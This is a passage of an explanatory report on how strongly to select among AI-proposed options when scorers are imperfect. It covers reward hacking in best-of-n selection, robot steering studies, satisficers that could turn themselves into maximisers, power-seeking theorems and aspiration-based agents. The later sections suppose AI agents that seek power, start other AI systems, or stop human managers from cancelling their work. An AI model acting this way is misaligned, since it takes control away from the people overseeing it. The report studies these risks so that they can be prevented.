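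The difference follows from the approximate formula. If the true rate is *k* times the estimate, the hospital loses about 7.4 × (√*k* − 1)² points compared with the best setting. Replacing *k* with 1/*k* divides this loss by *k*, so underestimating the rate by a factor of *k* loses *k* times as many points as overestimating it by the same factor.

A hospital unsure which of two rates is right should use their average, because the expected loss from exploits is proportional to the rate. If 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, the average is 0.55% and the best *q* is about 0.35, which gives 66 points on average, compared with 53 for *q* = 0.15.

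Auditing more plans justifies stronger selection, but slowly. If the hospital audits *m* randomly chosen plans and finds no exploit, it can be 95% confident that the exploit rate is below about 3/*m*. A clean audit of 300 plans supports *q* = 0.47, one of 3,000 supports 0.15, and one of 30,000 supports 0.05. The audit doesn't measure how bad an undiscovered exploit would be, so the hospital has to set the figure of −1,000 using its own judgement of the worst a plan could do.

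### Deriving the cut-off from the score's accuracy

A chooser who has decided how much hidden cost to accept can use Taylor's theorem to calculate *q*. Gillen, an AI alignment researcher formerly at MIRI, objected in January 2023 that choosers don't know the costs or how much cost they should accept. He proposed deriving the cut-off from the accuracy of the score instead.

The chooser first tests the scorer on ordinary options that were not used to build it, then adds a statistical margin to the measured error to get an upper limit on the average error. Next, the chooser considers every pattern of true values consistent with that limit and picks the lottery over options that has the best worst-case result. If the limit applies to the average gap between score and true value, the best lottery is always a random draw from some top fraction of the options, ranked by score.

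For a finite list of options, the shortlist to draw from is quick to calculate. It starts with the highest-scoring plan and includes each next plan down as long as that plan's score exceeds the true value that a draw from the plans above it guarantees. With the ten plans A to J and an average hidden cost of at most 6 points, the shortlist ends with D, because the next plan, B, scores 67 and the draw already guarantees 68.5 points. If the average hidden cost is at most 1 point, the shortlist contains only G and E. If it may be as high as 20, the shortlist contains seven plans and a draw from it guarantees about 45 points.

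Gillen's own version uses more information, because its scorer gives a range of plausible true values for each option, with probabilities. The best lottery then sometimes excludes the highest-scoring options because their estimates are too uncertain. In his toy example with 40 options, the effective *q* falls from 0.63 to 0.02 as the information about true value improves.

A tight limit is hard to get. Suppose the hospital audits 3,000 plans, finds no shortfall, and knows only that hidden costs lie between 0 and 1,110 points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, then gives a limit of about 25 points on the average hidden cost, with 95% confidence. The corresponding *q* is 0.70, which is worth 63.5 points at the true exploit rate. The same audit supported *q* = 0.15 when the hospital could assume that every plan was either accurately scored or an exploit. Gillen acknowledges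 that his method permits strong selection only when the chooser is very certain about true value. He has since written that most of his posts from before mid-2023 don't represent his current views on how difficult alignment is.

### How many turning points to expect

All these calculations require an estimate of the scorer's errors. Another approach is to select at several strengths, measure the true value of the selected options each time, and look for the peak. The search is easiest if there is only one peak.

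Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the strength beyond which true value falls the *hacking threshold*. They state a theorem that expected true value either moves in one direction as selection strengthens or turns exactly once. It has three conditions:

- Stronger selection always raises the odds of a higher-scoring option against a lower-scoring one. Best-of-*n* satisfies this, since the odds between percentiles *u*₂ and *u*₁ are (*u*₂/*u*₁)ⁿ⁻¹.
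- The proportional change in an option's probability, as selection strengthens slightly, increases with its score.
- True value has an upper and a lower limit.

These conditions are not enough. Suppose the bottom half of options by score are worth 50 points each, and those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are worth 100. The top 1% are worth nothing, except for the top 0.01%, which are worth 100. Best-of-*n* then averages 74 points with one option, 94 with five, 6 with 500 and 63 with 10,000. The average rises, falls and rises again, although all three conditions hold. The proof fails because it applies a classical theorem about sign changes, which requires a fixed function, to a function that varies with the strength of selection.

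*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the curve of true value against *n* in best-of-*n* can't have more turning points than the curve of options' average true value against their score percentile. So if average true value turns at most once as the score rises, as it does at the hospital, the best-of-*n* curve has at most one peak.

The proof is based on the effect of adding one more option. A new option changes the choice only if it beats the current winner. The chance that it moves the winner from below a given percentile *u* to above it is *u*ⁿ(1 − *u*), because all *n* earlier options must fall below *u* and the new one above it. This chance is greatest at *u* = *n*/(*n* + 1), so as the pool grows, the effect of another option depends on true values closer to the top. Adding up these effects can smooth out turns in the plot but never create new ones.

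If true value does turn at most once, its direction at the two ends of the score range separates the four cases that Khalaf and colleagues describe:

| At the lowest scores, true value | At the highest scores, true value | As selection strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| rises with the score | rises with the score | steady improvement |
| rises with the score | falls with the score | improvement, then decline ("reward hacking") |
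| falls with the score | rises with the score | decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") |
| falls with the score | falls with the score | decline from the start |

The second case can look like the last one, because a pool can't contain fewer than one option. With 5% exploits, the hospital's true values still rise with score across the ordinary plans and fall only among the top scorers. But an unselected plan is worth −2.5 points and the higher-scoring of two is worth −37, so even the mildest selection does harm.

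### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues turn the search for the threshold into an algorithm, HedgeTune. For best-of-*n*, it works as follows:

1. Collect options whose scores and true values are both known.
2. Replace each score with its percentile *u* among all the scores.
3. For a trial value of *n*, average *V*(*u*) × (1 + *n* ln *u*) × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ over the options, where *V*(*u*) is the true value at percentile *u*. The sign of the result shows whether a slightly larger *n* would raise or lower expected true value.
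4. Adjust *n* until the average is zero, then round to a whole number.

The factor 1 + *n* ln *u* is positive only above the percentile e^(−1/*n*). At *n* = 9, for example, a slightly larger pool makes plans above about the 89th percentile more likely to be chosen and the rest less likely. The threshold is the value of *n* at which the resulting gains and losses in true value cancel. With perfect information about the hospital's plans, the calculation gives *n* ≈ 8.6, which rounds to the nine found earlier.

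A zero can mark the worst strength rather than the best if true value falls before it and rises after it, so the chooser should also look at the curve on either side.

For soft best-of-*n*, the pool size stays fixed and the algorithm adjusts the temperature. The threshold is the temperature at which score percentile and true value no longer correlate within a pool, on average, with each option weighted by its chance of selection. This version is harder to solve, and Khalaf and colleagues note that their guarantee of a single turning point doesn't apply to it.

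Because soft best-of-*n* has two settings, they also propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, *μ*. The chooser draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean *μ*, generates one more option than that, and takes the highest-scoring one. The winner falls below percentile *u* with probability *u*e^(−*μ*(1 − *u*)). When scores are evenly spread, this rule closely approximates the ideal exponential weights, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher at the same average score.

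At the hospital, Best-of-Poisson with an average of nine plans is worth 79.3 points, slightly less than best-of-nine. It does much better there than exponential weights because it uses only the order of the scores, so an exploit gains nothing from scoring ten points above the best ordinary plan. The parameter *μ* can also take any positive value, so it can be adjusted more finely than a whole number of options.

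### Two experiments with a known true value

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a small language model to write 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They treated a reward model's rating of each summary as its true value. The proxy score matched that value except at the top, where they reversed the order so that better summaries scored lower. The reversed region covered between 5% and 20% of the summaries, depending on the version. They measured success by the chance that the selected summary was at least 10% better than a random one.

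Both best-of-*n* and Best-of-Poisson improved at first and then got worse as selection got stronger, and HedgeTune found the peaks. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-*n* at its best temperature did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-*n* once the pool reached around 50 summaries. In a pool that size, there is a 92% chance that the top-scoring summary comes from the reversed 5%.

In the other experiment, the scorers' errors arose from training. The researchers had 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 requests and treated a large reward model's ratings as the true values. They trained small proxies, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons between answers. In half the conditions, they corrupted 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters. They then applied the selection rules to 800 requests.

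Overoptimisation was worse with corrupted comparisons and with less training data. Selecting by some proxies lowered true value from the start, so choosing at random was best. With other proxies, true value fell or stayed flat and then rose again in very large pools. Where true value had a peak, soft best-of-*n* with a well-chosen temperature reached it and then stayed nearly level as the pool grew. But the researchers chose that temperature with access to the true values, so the result shows what good tuning can achieve rather than what someone without those values would get.

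HedgeTune has the same requirement. Khalaf and colleagues describe it as a one-time calibration and suggest using a stronger but slower scorer if human evaluations are unavailable. The sample also has to contain the errors that matter. If the hospital evaluated 1,000 random plans, there would be a 37% chance that none was an exploit, and HedgeTune would then find no threshold.

### Robots with a faulty simulator

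Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, tested selection on a simulated robot arm. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A scorer simulated five steps of each sequence and rated it, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The robot carried out the highest-rated sequence, and the process repeated for up to 200 steps.

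The study ran each of 60 task cases ten times. The tasks included placing a book and handing over a can without touching a simulated human hand. The researchers gave the scorer one of three controlled faults: its object positions were wrong, typically by around ten centimetres in each direction, or its simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly. The robot always moved in the correct simulator, so the researchers could compare each predicted score with an accurate one.

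| Average over all 60 cases | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty scorers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, accurate scorer | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, selection with faulty scorers still achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion, but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

Some tasks went much worse. In one group involving human hands, with the arm simulated as too responsive, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a banana-placing task, violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50, even though the robot completed the task every time. The researchers say they picked these examples after seeing the results, and a single task has only ten runs. With 18 runs per case instead of ten, the decline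 in the human-hands group persisted, but a similar decline in an obstacle-avoidance group weakened.

In both of those groups, the average predicted score itself fell between 30 and 75 candidates. But the score can also miss a decline by rising while the true value falls. The paper's clearest case is a frying-pan task, where the predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196 while their accurate score fell from just above zero to just below it.

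### Harms that the scorer misses

Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing an unsafe action. The scorer may predict the violation but give the action a progress score high enough that it is chosen anyway, which a stricter rule can prevent. Or the scorer may miss the violation.

To isolate missed violations, they took recorded decisions from 40 of the cases. For each decision, they selected the action with the most predicted progress among those the scorer rated as safe. This rule chose an unsafe action 95 times with five candidates per decision and 161 times with 75. A filter based on the same scorer can't remove these actions, because the scorer has already rated them as safe.

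Part of the increase may come from how the researchers counted. At 268 decisions, none of the first five candidates looked safe, so the rule chose nothing and the researchers left these decisions out of the count. With 75 candidates, every decision had at least one that looked safe. But missed violations also rose with the other two faults, from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. The researchers counted these in separate runs that used the ordinary combined score.

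Soft selection among the 75 candidates helped a little. At the best of four temperatures, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% with the weak-arm fault, from 47.8% to 52.2% with the strong-arm fault, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with misjudged positions. Violations fell by about two percentage points in each case. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so if the runs are independent, a gain of four points is only about one and a half standard errors. The researchers also picked the best temperatures on the same tasks, which may inflate the gains.

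They set the temperature relative to the typical spread of scores among the candidates for one decision. The best results came at a sixteenth of that spread for the weak arm, an eighth for the strong arm and half for misjudged positions. This scaling allows comparison between scorers that use different units, but testing is still necessary.

They also tried recalibration, which changes the weights given to safety and progress. This follows *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which proposes using a small set of verified examples to weight several models by their reliability. In the human-hands group, recalibration together with soft selection reversed the decline, and safe completion rose from 80% to 86% as the number of candidates grew from 30 to 75. Across all test cases for the strong-arm fault, however, it raised safe completion only from 52.3% to 53.9%. With the weak arm, it lowered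 safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and increased violations.

With misjudged positions, recalibration set the weight on safety to zero. Safe completion rose by about two points, but violations also rose by about one point. The fitting procedure maximised the average accurate score, and a noisy safety rating barely raised that average. A chooser who wants to limit harm therefore has to track harm separately when tuning.

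### A test procedure

A chooser can test a selection rule before relying on it in these steps:

1. Gather requests like those the rule will face, generate a pool for each, and obtain the true values of the options. Set half of the requests aside.
2. On the other half, plot average score and average true value for several strengths of selection, starting with no selection.
3. At each strength, count the harmful options that passed every check.
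4. Choose the strength with the best true value and an acceptable number of missed harms. If the curve is nearly flat, take the weaker setting.
5. Try that strength on the requests set aside, and compare it with no selection.

One set of evaluated pools is enough to test every smaller pool size. Gui, Shao and colleagues rank the *K* options in a pool from the lowest score to the highest. If the chooser drew *n* of them at random and took the one with the top score, the option at rank *j* would win with probability (*j* − 1 choose *n* − 1)/(*K* choose *n*). With *n* = 2, the top option of 32 wins a sixteenth of the time. The expected result for each *n* is the sum of the options' true values, each weighted by its probability of winning.

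They applied a similar procedure to public data with 32 answers per request, covering 13 reward models on five tasks, or 65 combinations. On one half of each data set, they compared the average true value of the four top-scoring answers with the average of all 32. If the top four had the lower average, they chose the best pool size on that half and tested it on the other half.

The top answers were worse than average in six of the 65 combinations, all in a programming task. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two programs, and its accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing among 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. Limiting the pool size improved accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six combinations, but by less than one point across all 65. A softened rule based on ranks did about as well.

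The scorer's general ability to rank right answers above wrong ones predicted these failures almost as well as the true value of its top answers did. But it doesn't show at what pool size the failures start, which the chooser needs to know when setting that size.

The result applies only up to the pool size tested. In one simulation, the scoring errors had tails that must eventually make true value fall back to the average of unselected options as the pool grows, but true value was still rising at 512 options, the largest pool tested. A test that finds no decline with 32 options therefore doesn't show that there would be none with 1,000.

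The strength of selection also needs testing again when the set-up changes. When Gui, Shao and colleagues showed a reward model only the answers to maths problems, without the questions, the best pool size fell from 64 to four. It rose to 96 when they kept the question's place in the conversation but masked its text, so the format of the input probably mattered as well as the missing information. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) used a separate validation set to find the best strength before overoptimisation began. One method needed a setting of 0.5 and another 1.5, which the researchers attribute to the first method scoring unfinished answers.

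Rare disasters are the hardest part to test. When the hospital draws at random from the top 15% of plans, it picks an exploit 0.67% of the time, so 100 trial draws have a 51% chance of containing none. Evaluating the highest-scoring plans is more efficient because the exploits score higher than everything else. If the hospital generates 3,000 plans and evaluates the top 30, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit, compared with 3% if it evaluates 30 chosen at random. To catch harmful plans with slightly lower scores, the hospital should also evaluate a random sample from the fraction it intends to draw from.

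### When true values are unavailable

The hospital learns a plan's true value only after a year, so it may have to choose the strength of selection before it has any true values. It could ask experts to review the plans in detail, or use a slower, better forecasting model. The test would then measure agreement with the reviewers or the better model. If they miss the same flaw as the original scorer, they will also rate the exploit highly, and the test won't reveal it.

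Some signs of overoptimisation can be seen without knowing the options' true values. Winning options may score higher than anything in earlier audits, as an exploit at 110 would. They may start to resemble each other, or be unfamiliar by a measure like the one Yu and colleagues use. Two scorers that usually give similar scores may rate the winners differently. None of these signs proves that a plan is harmful, but each is a reason to examine the plan before adopting it.

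The distribution of scores is a poor substitute for true values. Gui, Shao and colleagues tested whether the spread of the top scores could predict where a smaller pool would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result was 0.36, compared with 0.98 for the measure that used true values. With a few true values, the chooser can also check whether the scorer still separates good options from bad ones in large pools. *Fixing the Broken Compass* found that reward models became worse at this as the number of samples grew, and that they could harm results on simple questions.

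Without a reliable check, the hospital has to set the strength of selection by the worst exploit rate it can't rule out. If that rate is 1%, a random draw from the top 47% of plans gives 53.9 points when the true rate is 1% and 74.2 when it is 0.1%. If the rate could be above about 4.8%, even an unselected plan might do more harm than good on average, and the hospital should evaluate a plan individually before adopting it.

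## Repeated choices and agents that choose for themselves

If the hospital draws one plan from the top tenth, it has a 1% chance of adopting an exploit. Over 100 independent draws, the chance of adopting at least one is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Whether this should change how strongly the hospital selects depends on how an exploit affects later decisions. If each exploit subtracts 1,000 points and the hospital carries on, the results add up. A hundred draws from the top tenth are worth 100 × 84.1 = 8,410 points on average, exploits included, and the best fraction to draw from is still about 15%, as for a single decision.

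Suppose instead that the first exploit causes a scandal, and the hospital loses 1,000 points and all the plans it would have adopted later. At *q* = 0.15, it has only a 51% chance of getting through all 100 plans, and the expected total is about 6,240 points. The best fraction is now about 31%, which raises that chance to 72% and the total to about 6,940. The best fraction is even larger for a longer series. If the series has no end, the hospital can expect about 1,000*q* ordinary plans before the first exploit, each worth about 100 − 50*q* points. The product of these is highest at *q* = 1, so the hospital should draw at random from all the plans.

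A hospital that wants less than a 1% chance of any exploit in 100 plans must keep the risk below about 0.01% per plan. No draw from the top can achieve that, because even unselected plans are exploits 0.1% of the time. The hospital would have to improve the AI system or screen its plans.

The 63% figure also assumes that the draws are independent. If the 1% is instead the chance that this version of the AI system has a flaw that corrupts every plan it writes, then 100 draws have a 1% chance of producing 100 exploits and a 99% chance of producing none. The expected number of exploits is the same, but the hospital can avoid most of the damage by waiting for the results of the first plans before adopting the rest.

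### Drawing a whole plan or each step

Risks can grow much faster when the choices are steps in one plan. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so if each of ten draws has a ratio cap of ten, a ten-step plan can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely.

Suppose a hospital chooses among an AI system's proposals ten times in a row. At each step, one in ten proposals is a small change to how the hospital records waiting patients, and these changes always score highest. Any one of them is harmless, but after all ten, nobody can tell who is waiting. If the hospital picks each proposal at random, the probability of making all ten changes is 10⁻¹⁰. If it draws each one from the top-scoring tenth, it makes all ten changes every time. If it instead asks for complete ten-step plans and draws one from the top tenth, the probability is at most 10⁻⁹.

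The whole-plan draw keeps the single-decision guarantee, with *H* now the average hidden cost of a complete plan, but it gives up many points. In the table, each step adds between 0 and 10 points, with every value equally likely and independent of the other steps.

| Procedure | Most it can multiply a plan's probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 50 |
| Draw each step from the top 79% | 10 | 60 |
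| Draw the whole plan from the top tenth | 10 | 66 |
| Draw each step from the top tenth | 10¹⁰ | 95 |

With the same overall cap of ten, choosing a whole plan scores 66 points, compared with 60 for choosing step by step. The 95 points in the last row come from far stronger selection than it appears. To average 95 by drawing whole plans, the hospital would have to draw from roughly the top one in 1.4 billion.

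Step-by-step draws do keep the guarantee if each step has its own hidden harm, unaffected by the other steps. The harms then add up, and a cap of ten per step multiplies their total by at most ten. Some harms fall between these cases because they depend on the situation an agent gets into rather than on any single step. The same one-line proof shows that these harms are limited by a cap on how often the agent enters each situation, compared with the base distribution. This cap uses the occupancy measure that Laidlaw and colleagues penalise. It does not help with the ten record changes unless the description of a situation includes which changes the hospital has already made.

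A plan that has to respond to events must also specify what to do in each situation that might arise, rather than list fixed steps. The hospital draws one complete set of these instructions, called a *policy*. The guarantee also requires the hospital to stick to the policy it drew. If it carries out the first step, asks for new plans for the remaining nine, and draws again from the top tenth, it is selecting step by step again. Each draw can add as much as 2.3 nats of KL divergence, so ten draws can add as much as 23. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the agent was allowed 20 nats and learned to say nothing.

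### Satisficers that can build maximisers

So far in this report, the AI system has proposed plans and the hospital has chosen among them. If the AI system also chooses, its options may include rewriting its own program or starting other AI systems. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that satisficing offers little protection in that case.

His example is an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and which accepts any course of action with an expected utility of at least 9. It is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. Unlike a maximiser, it has no need to turn the rest of the universe into paperclips. But suppose that some strategy reaches the target. A maximiser with the same abilities could follow that strategy or find a better one, so

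expected utility if a maximiser acts ≥ expected utility if a satisficer acts.

A satisficer can also reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser. If it can easily modify itself, this may be simpler than working out a strategy for reaching the target. Armstrong allows an exception when other agents punish maximisers.

The argument shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer, which is a weaker claim than the title's. As with the chess player who has several winning moves, the threshold alone doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes. A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example where it does. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is about to enter a game show where a coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to the next round. In that round she is offered 9, and if she declines, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would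 accept the 9, so her expected result before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which misses her target. As a maximiser she would decline the 9 and get 10, so her expected result would be exactly 9. She can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

Another reader objected that this depends on what "satisficer" means. If Sally's utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, 9 and 10 are worth the same to her, and becoming a maximiser of paperclips gains her nothing. Armstrong replied that such an agent already maximises a utility function with an upper limit. His argument applies to agents that would prefer more but settle for enough. He also accepted that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she chose a complete strategy before the toss, since she could plan to decline the 9.

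Requiring that the agent's expected utility never fall below the target again doesn't help either. Armstrong pointed out that the agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the target, because no bad news could then lower its expectations.

An agent does have a reason not to become a maximiser if overshooting counts as failure. One reader suggested a utility of 1 when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A paperclip maximiser would make far more than 11, so becoming one would give this agent a utility of 0. Armstrong's later post *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) considers agents of this general kind, whose goal is a function of expected utility that rises over some ranges and falls over others.

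A top-fraction draw limits the danger differently, through its ratio cap, but repetition weakens this protection too. If the base probability of starting a maximiser is one in 10,000 and that option scores in the top tenth, an agent drawing from the top tenth has a one in 1,000 chance of starting it at each decision. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance rises to 63%. Once started, the maximiser may go on acting without any cap.

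### Counting goals

An agent can also protect its ability to reach a goal by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a tendency to keep options open does not depend on maximising. Seeking power here means moving to positions from which the agent could do well on many different goals.

The first example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, in some order. There are six ways to assign these values, two for each value that death can have. The table shows how likely Pac-Man is to survive under several decision rules.

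| Rule | Death worth 0 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest value | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Take the lowest value | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick at random among values of 3 or more | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Exponential weights, temperature 1 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Best of two random draws | 89% | 67% | 44% |

In every row, Pac-Man stays alive two thirds of the time on average. These rules depend only on the values, and each outcome has each value equally often across the six assignments, so each outcome is chosen equally often. Two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to stay alive. A softer rule spreads the deaths differently over the possible goals but can't change the average. Choosing at random regardless of the values also gives two thirds.

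The general theorem concerns a set of outcomes *A* and a larger set *B*. A decision rule is *retargetable* from *A* to *B* if, whenever its goal makes it favour *A*, swapping the values of some outcomes makes it favour *B*. In Pac-Man, if death has the highest value, swapping that value with the cherry's makes a maximiser go for the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes it go for the apple. The proof works by counting these swaps. If there are *n* of them, each version of the goal that favours *A* can be turned into *n* versions that favour *B*. Provided that no two of these versions are the same, at least *n* times as many versions favour *B* as favour *A*. If going right leads to 500 times as many outcomes as going left, at least 500 times as many versions favour going right.

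Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximising, minimising, exponential weights, satisficing, best-of-*k* and quantilizing. More generally, it holds for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, as long as *B* contains *n* copies of *A* and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. Their satisficer picks at random from the outcomes above its threshold, their best-of-*k* rule draws *k* options with equal probability, and their quantilizer uses a uniform base distribution.

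That last condition excludes the kind of quantilizer that Taylor had in mind. Suppose Pac-Man's base distribution gives death a probability of 98% and each fruit 1%. If he draws from the top half, he survives 4% of the time when death is worth 0, 2% when it is worth 5, and never when it is worth 10. He is more likely to die than survive under all six assignments, even though survival offers more outcomes. Likewise, if a human-like base distribution rarely contains attempts to gain control, a quantilizer can rarely make them, even though they make more outcomes possible. A human-like base distribution can also favour actions that make more outcomes possible, because people often like to keep their options open.

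The conclusion, like the random draw in Everitt and colleagues' example, depends on what counts as an option. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose all of them lead to death except climbing down a ladder. If goals assign values to first actions, at least four times as many versions of a goal favour the other actions as favour the ladder. If goals assign values to where the player ends up, most versions favour the ladder, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second case both more worrying and more useful in practice.

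Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to discuss training. The DQN algorithm explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so it can't train an agent to leave, whatever the rewards are. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would find a key in the first room and a sword elsewhere. If it trains agents to stay in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it train them to leave. Better training methods therefore seem more retargetable, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently capable ones will, for most rewards, produce agents that seek power in the real world.

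The theorem doesn't establish this. It counts every reordering of a goal equally, whereas developers choose rewards for particular purposes, and the reorderings they would never use may be most of those counted. It also describes how outcomes change with the rewards, but a trained agent may have a goal other than its reward. Turner and Tadepalli accept the second point and rely on a further conjecture that different rewards would instil different internal goals. They list three cases where their results are inapplicable or not concerning: when the AI system's goals match human interests, when its decisions aren't retargetable, and when they are retargetable only over immediate actions.

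### Targets with an upper limit

A rule that considers something besides expected utility falls outside the general theorem. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), develops agents that use such rules. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) introduces the project's series of posts about these agents, which began in March 2024. The agent gets a target, called an *aspiration*, for the expected value of some measured quantity. The target can have an upper limit as well as a lower one.

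In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) work out how an agent can meet such a target over many steps. Suppose the hospital gives an AI agent two years to cut recorded waits by an expected total of 60 points. In the first year, the agent can open evening clinics, which cut waits by 30 points. In the second year, the hospital is equally likely to be well staffed or short-staffed. The agent can then choose measures that cut waits by 0 to 60 points if the hospital is well staffed, or by 0 to 40 points if it is short-staffed.

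1. Working backwards from the end, the agent finds the lowest and highest expected totals that each action still allows. For evening clinics, the lowest is 30 and the highest is 30 + (60 + 40)/2 = 80.
2. It finds where the target lies in that range. A target of 60 is 60% of the way from 30 to 80.
3. After it has acted and seen the result, it sets its new target at the same relative position in the new range. That is 36 points if the hospital is well staffed and 24 if it is short-staffed.

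The total is then 66 or 54 points, which averages 60. After bad luck, the agent lowers its target rather than pushing harder. An agent that insisted on 60 points in every case would demand 30 of the possible 40 from a short-staffed hospital.

Sometimes the target lies outside an action's range. Suppose one action leads to at least 70 points and another to at most 50. The agent can toss a coin to choose between them, then aim for 70 with the first or 50 with the second. The average is again 60.

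Every step preserves the average and keeps the new target within reach. The expected total therefore meets the target if the target is achievable at the start and the agent's model of its environment is correct. The proof also assumes a finite environment in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. Unlike the ratio cap for step-by-step draws, this guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of steps grows.

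The method also works for several quantities at once. An instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each, limits the number of apples, the number of oranges and the total cost. With two quantities, the agent finds three reference policies whose expected results form the corners of a triangle. It can reach any point inside the triangle by mixing the policies. At each step, it shifts the target region and, if necessary, shrinks it to fit inside the triangle for the action it is considering. In general, *d* quantities need *d* + 1 reference policies. In numerical experiments on random environments, the number of attempts needed to find them was roughly proportional to *d*.

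Satisficing is the special case where the target for one quantity runs from some minimum up to the highest achievable value. Dima and colleagues point out that an agent that starts with such a target may not keep it, because the range can shrink along the way. Its upper end may then fall below the highest value still possible, in which case the agent avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

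### Choosing among the ways to meet a target

The guarantee covers the measured quantity, here the hospital's score. Suppose the hospital wants an expected score of exactly 80. An agent could adopt an exploit that scores 110 with probability 8/11 and do nothing otherwise. This meets the target but loses about 727 points of true value on average. The same objection applies to Armstrong's problem, since an agent could start a maximiser with some probability, do too little otherwise, and still meet the target on average.

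Something else therefore has to choose among the many ways to meet a target. At each step, the algorithm lets the agent pick one candidate action freely, then mixes in others only as far as it must to keep the average on target. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria for the free choice:

- The agent can prefer actions that keep the variation in the total small.
- If there is a default policy, perhaps learned from people doing similar work, the agent can stay close to it in KL divergence.
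- It can avoid a high *disordering potential*, which is the greatest unpredictability that the agent could cause from its new position if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned.

They measure the last of these as entropy and compute it backwards from the end. The potential of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(*H*) over the available actions, where *H* is the potential after each action, not the average hidden cost. If each action has only one possible result, the potential is the logarithm of the number of courses of action still open, which is 6.9 for 1,000 courses and 2.3 for ten. The criterion therefore penalises keeping options open, which most goals favour according to Turner and Tadepalli's theorem.

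Dima and colleagues warn against fully minimising any of these criteria, since an imperfect safety measure can cause the same problems as an imperfect score. They propose combining the criteria into a penalty and drawing actions at random, with exponential weights that favour a low penalty. As with quantilizing, this is safe only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones.

The evidence for these designs is still mostly theoretical. The numerical tests in Dima and colleagues' paper cover the computing required and preliminary attempts at learning the reference policies, but they don't show whether the criteria prevent harm. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a report on a two-month internship that Heitzig supervised, adapts two standard learning algorithms to aim for a given average reward. Its preliminary results were promising in multi-armed bandits, simple tasks where an agent repeatedly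 chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

### Modest goals and human interference

A modest goal can still conflict with human interests. An agent whose goal is only a few trillion paperclips might treat people as a threat because they could switch it off. As with the hospital's target of 80 points, limiting the amount doesn't stop the agent from trying to make success more certain, in this case by getting rid of people.

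A target can also limit how certain a result needs to be. Dima and colleagues describe goals that require some events to have at least a given probability, below 100%, and others to have at most a given probability. The hospital could ask for a 90% chance of cutting waits and at most a 1% chance that any patient goes untreated. Once an agent has reached 90%, it has no reason to raise the chance further.

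This reply works only if the agent can reach the required probability without interfering. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the hospital's managers will cancel the project. If the agent lets them decide freely, its chance of success is at most 80%, so it can meet a 90% target only by preventing them from cancelling. With a 75% target, it wouldn't need to stop them, but it might still do so and then put less effort into the project. Ruling that out requires another criterion, such as staying close to what human staff would do.

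The backward calculation can reveal the conflict before the agent acts. If the hospital removes every action that would stop the managers from cancelling, the calculation gives a highest achievable probability of 80%, and the agent can report that it can't meet a target of 90%. This only works if the hospital recognises those actions in the agent's model, including indirect ones such as starting another AI system that would stop the managers.
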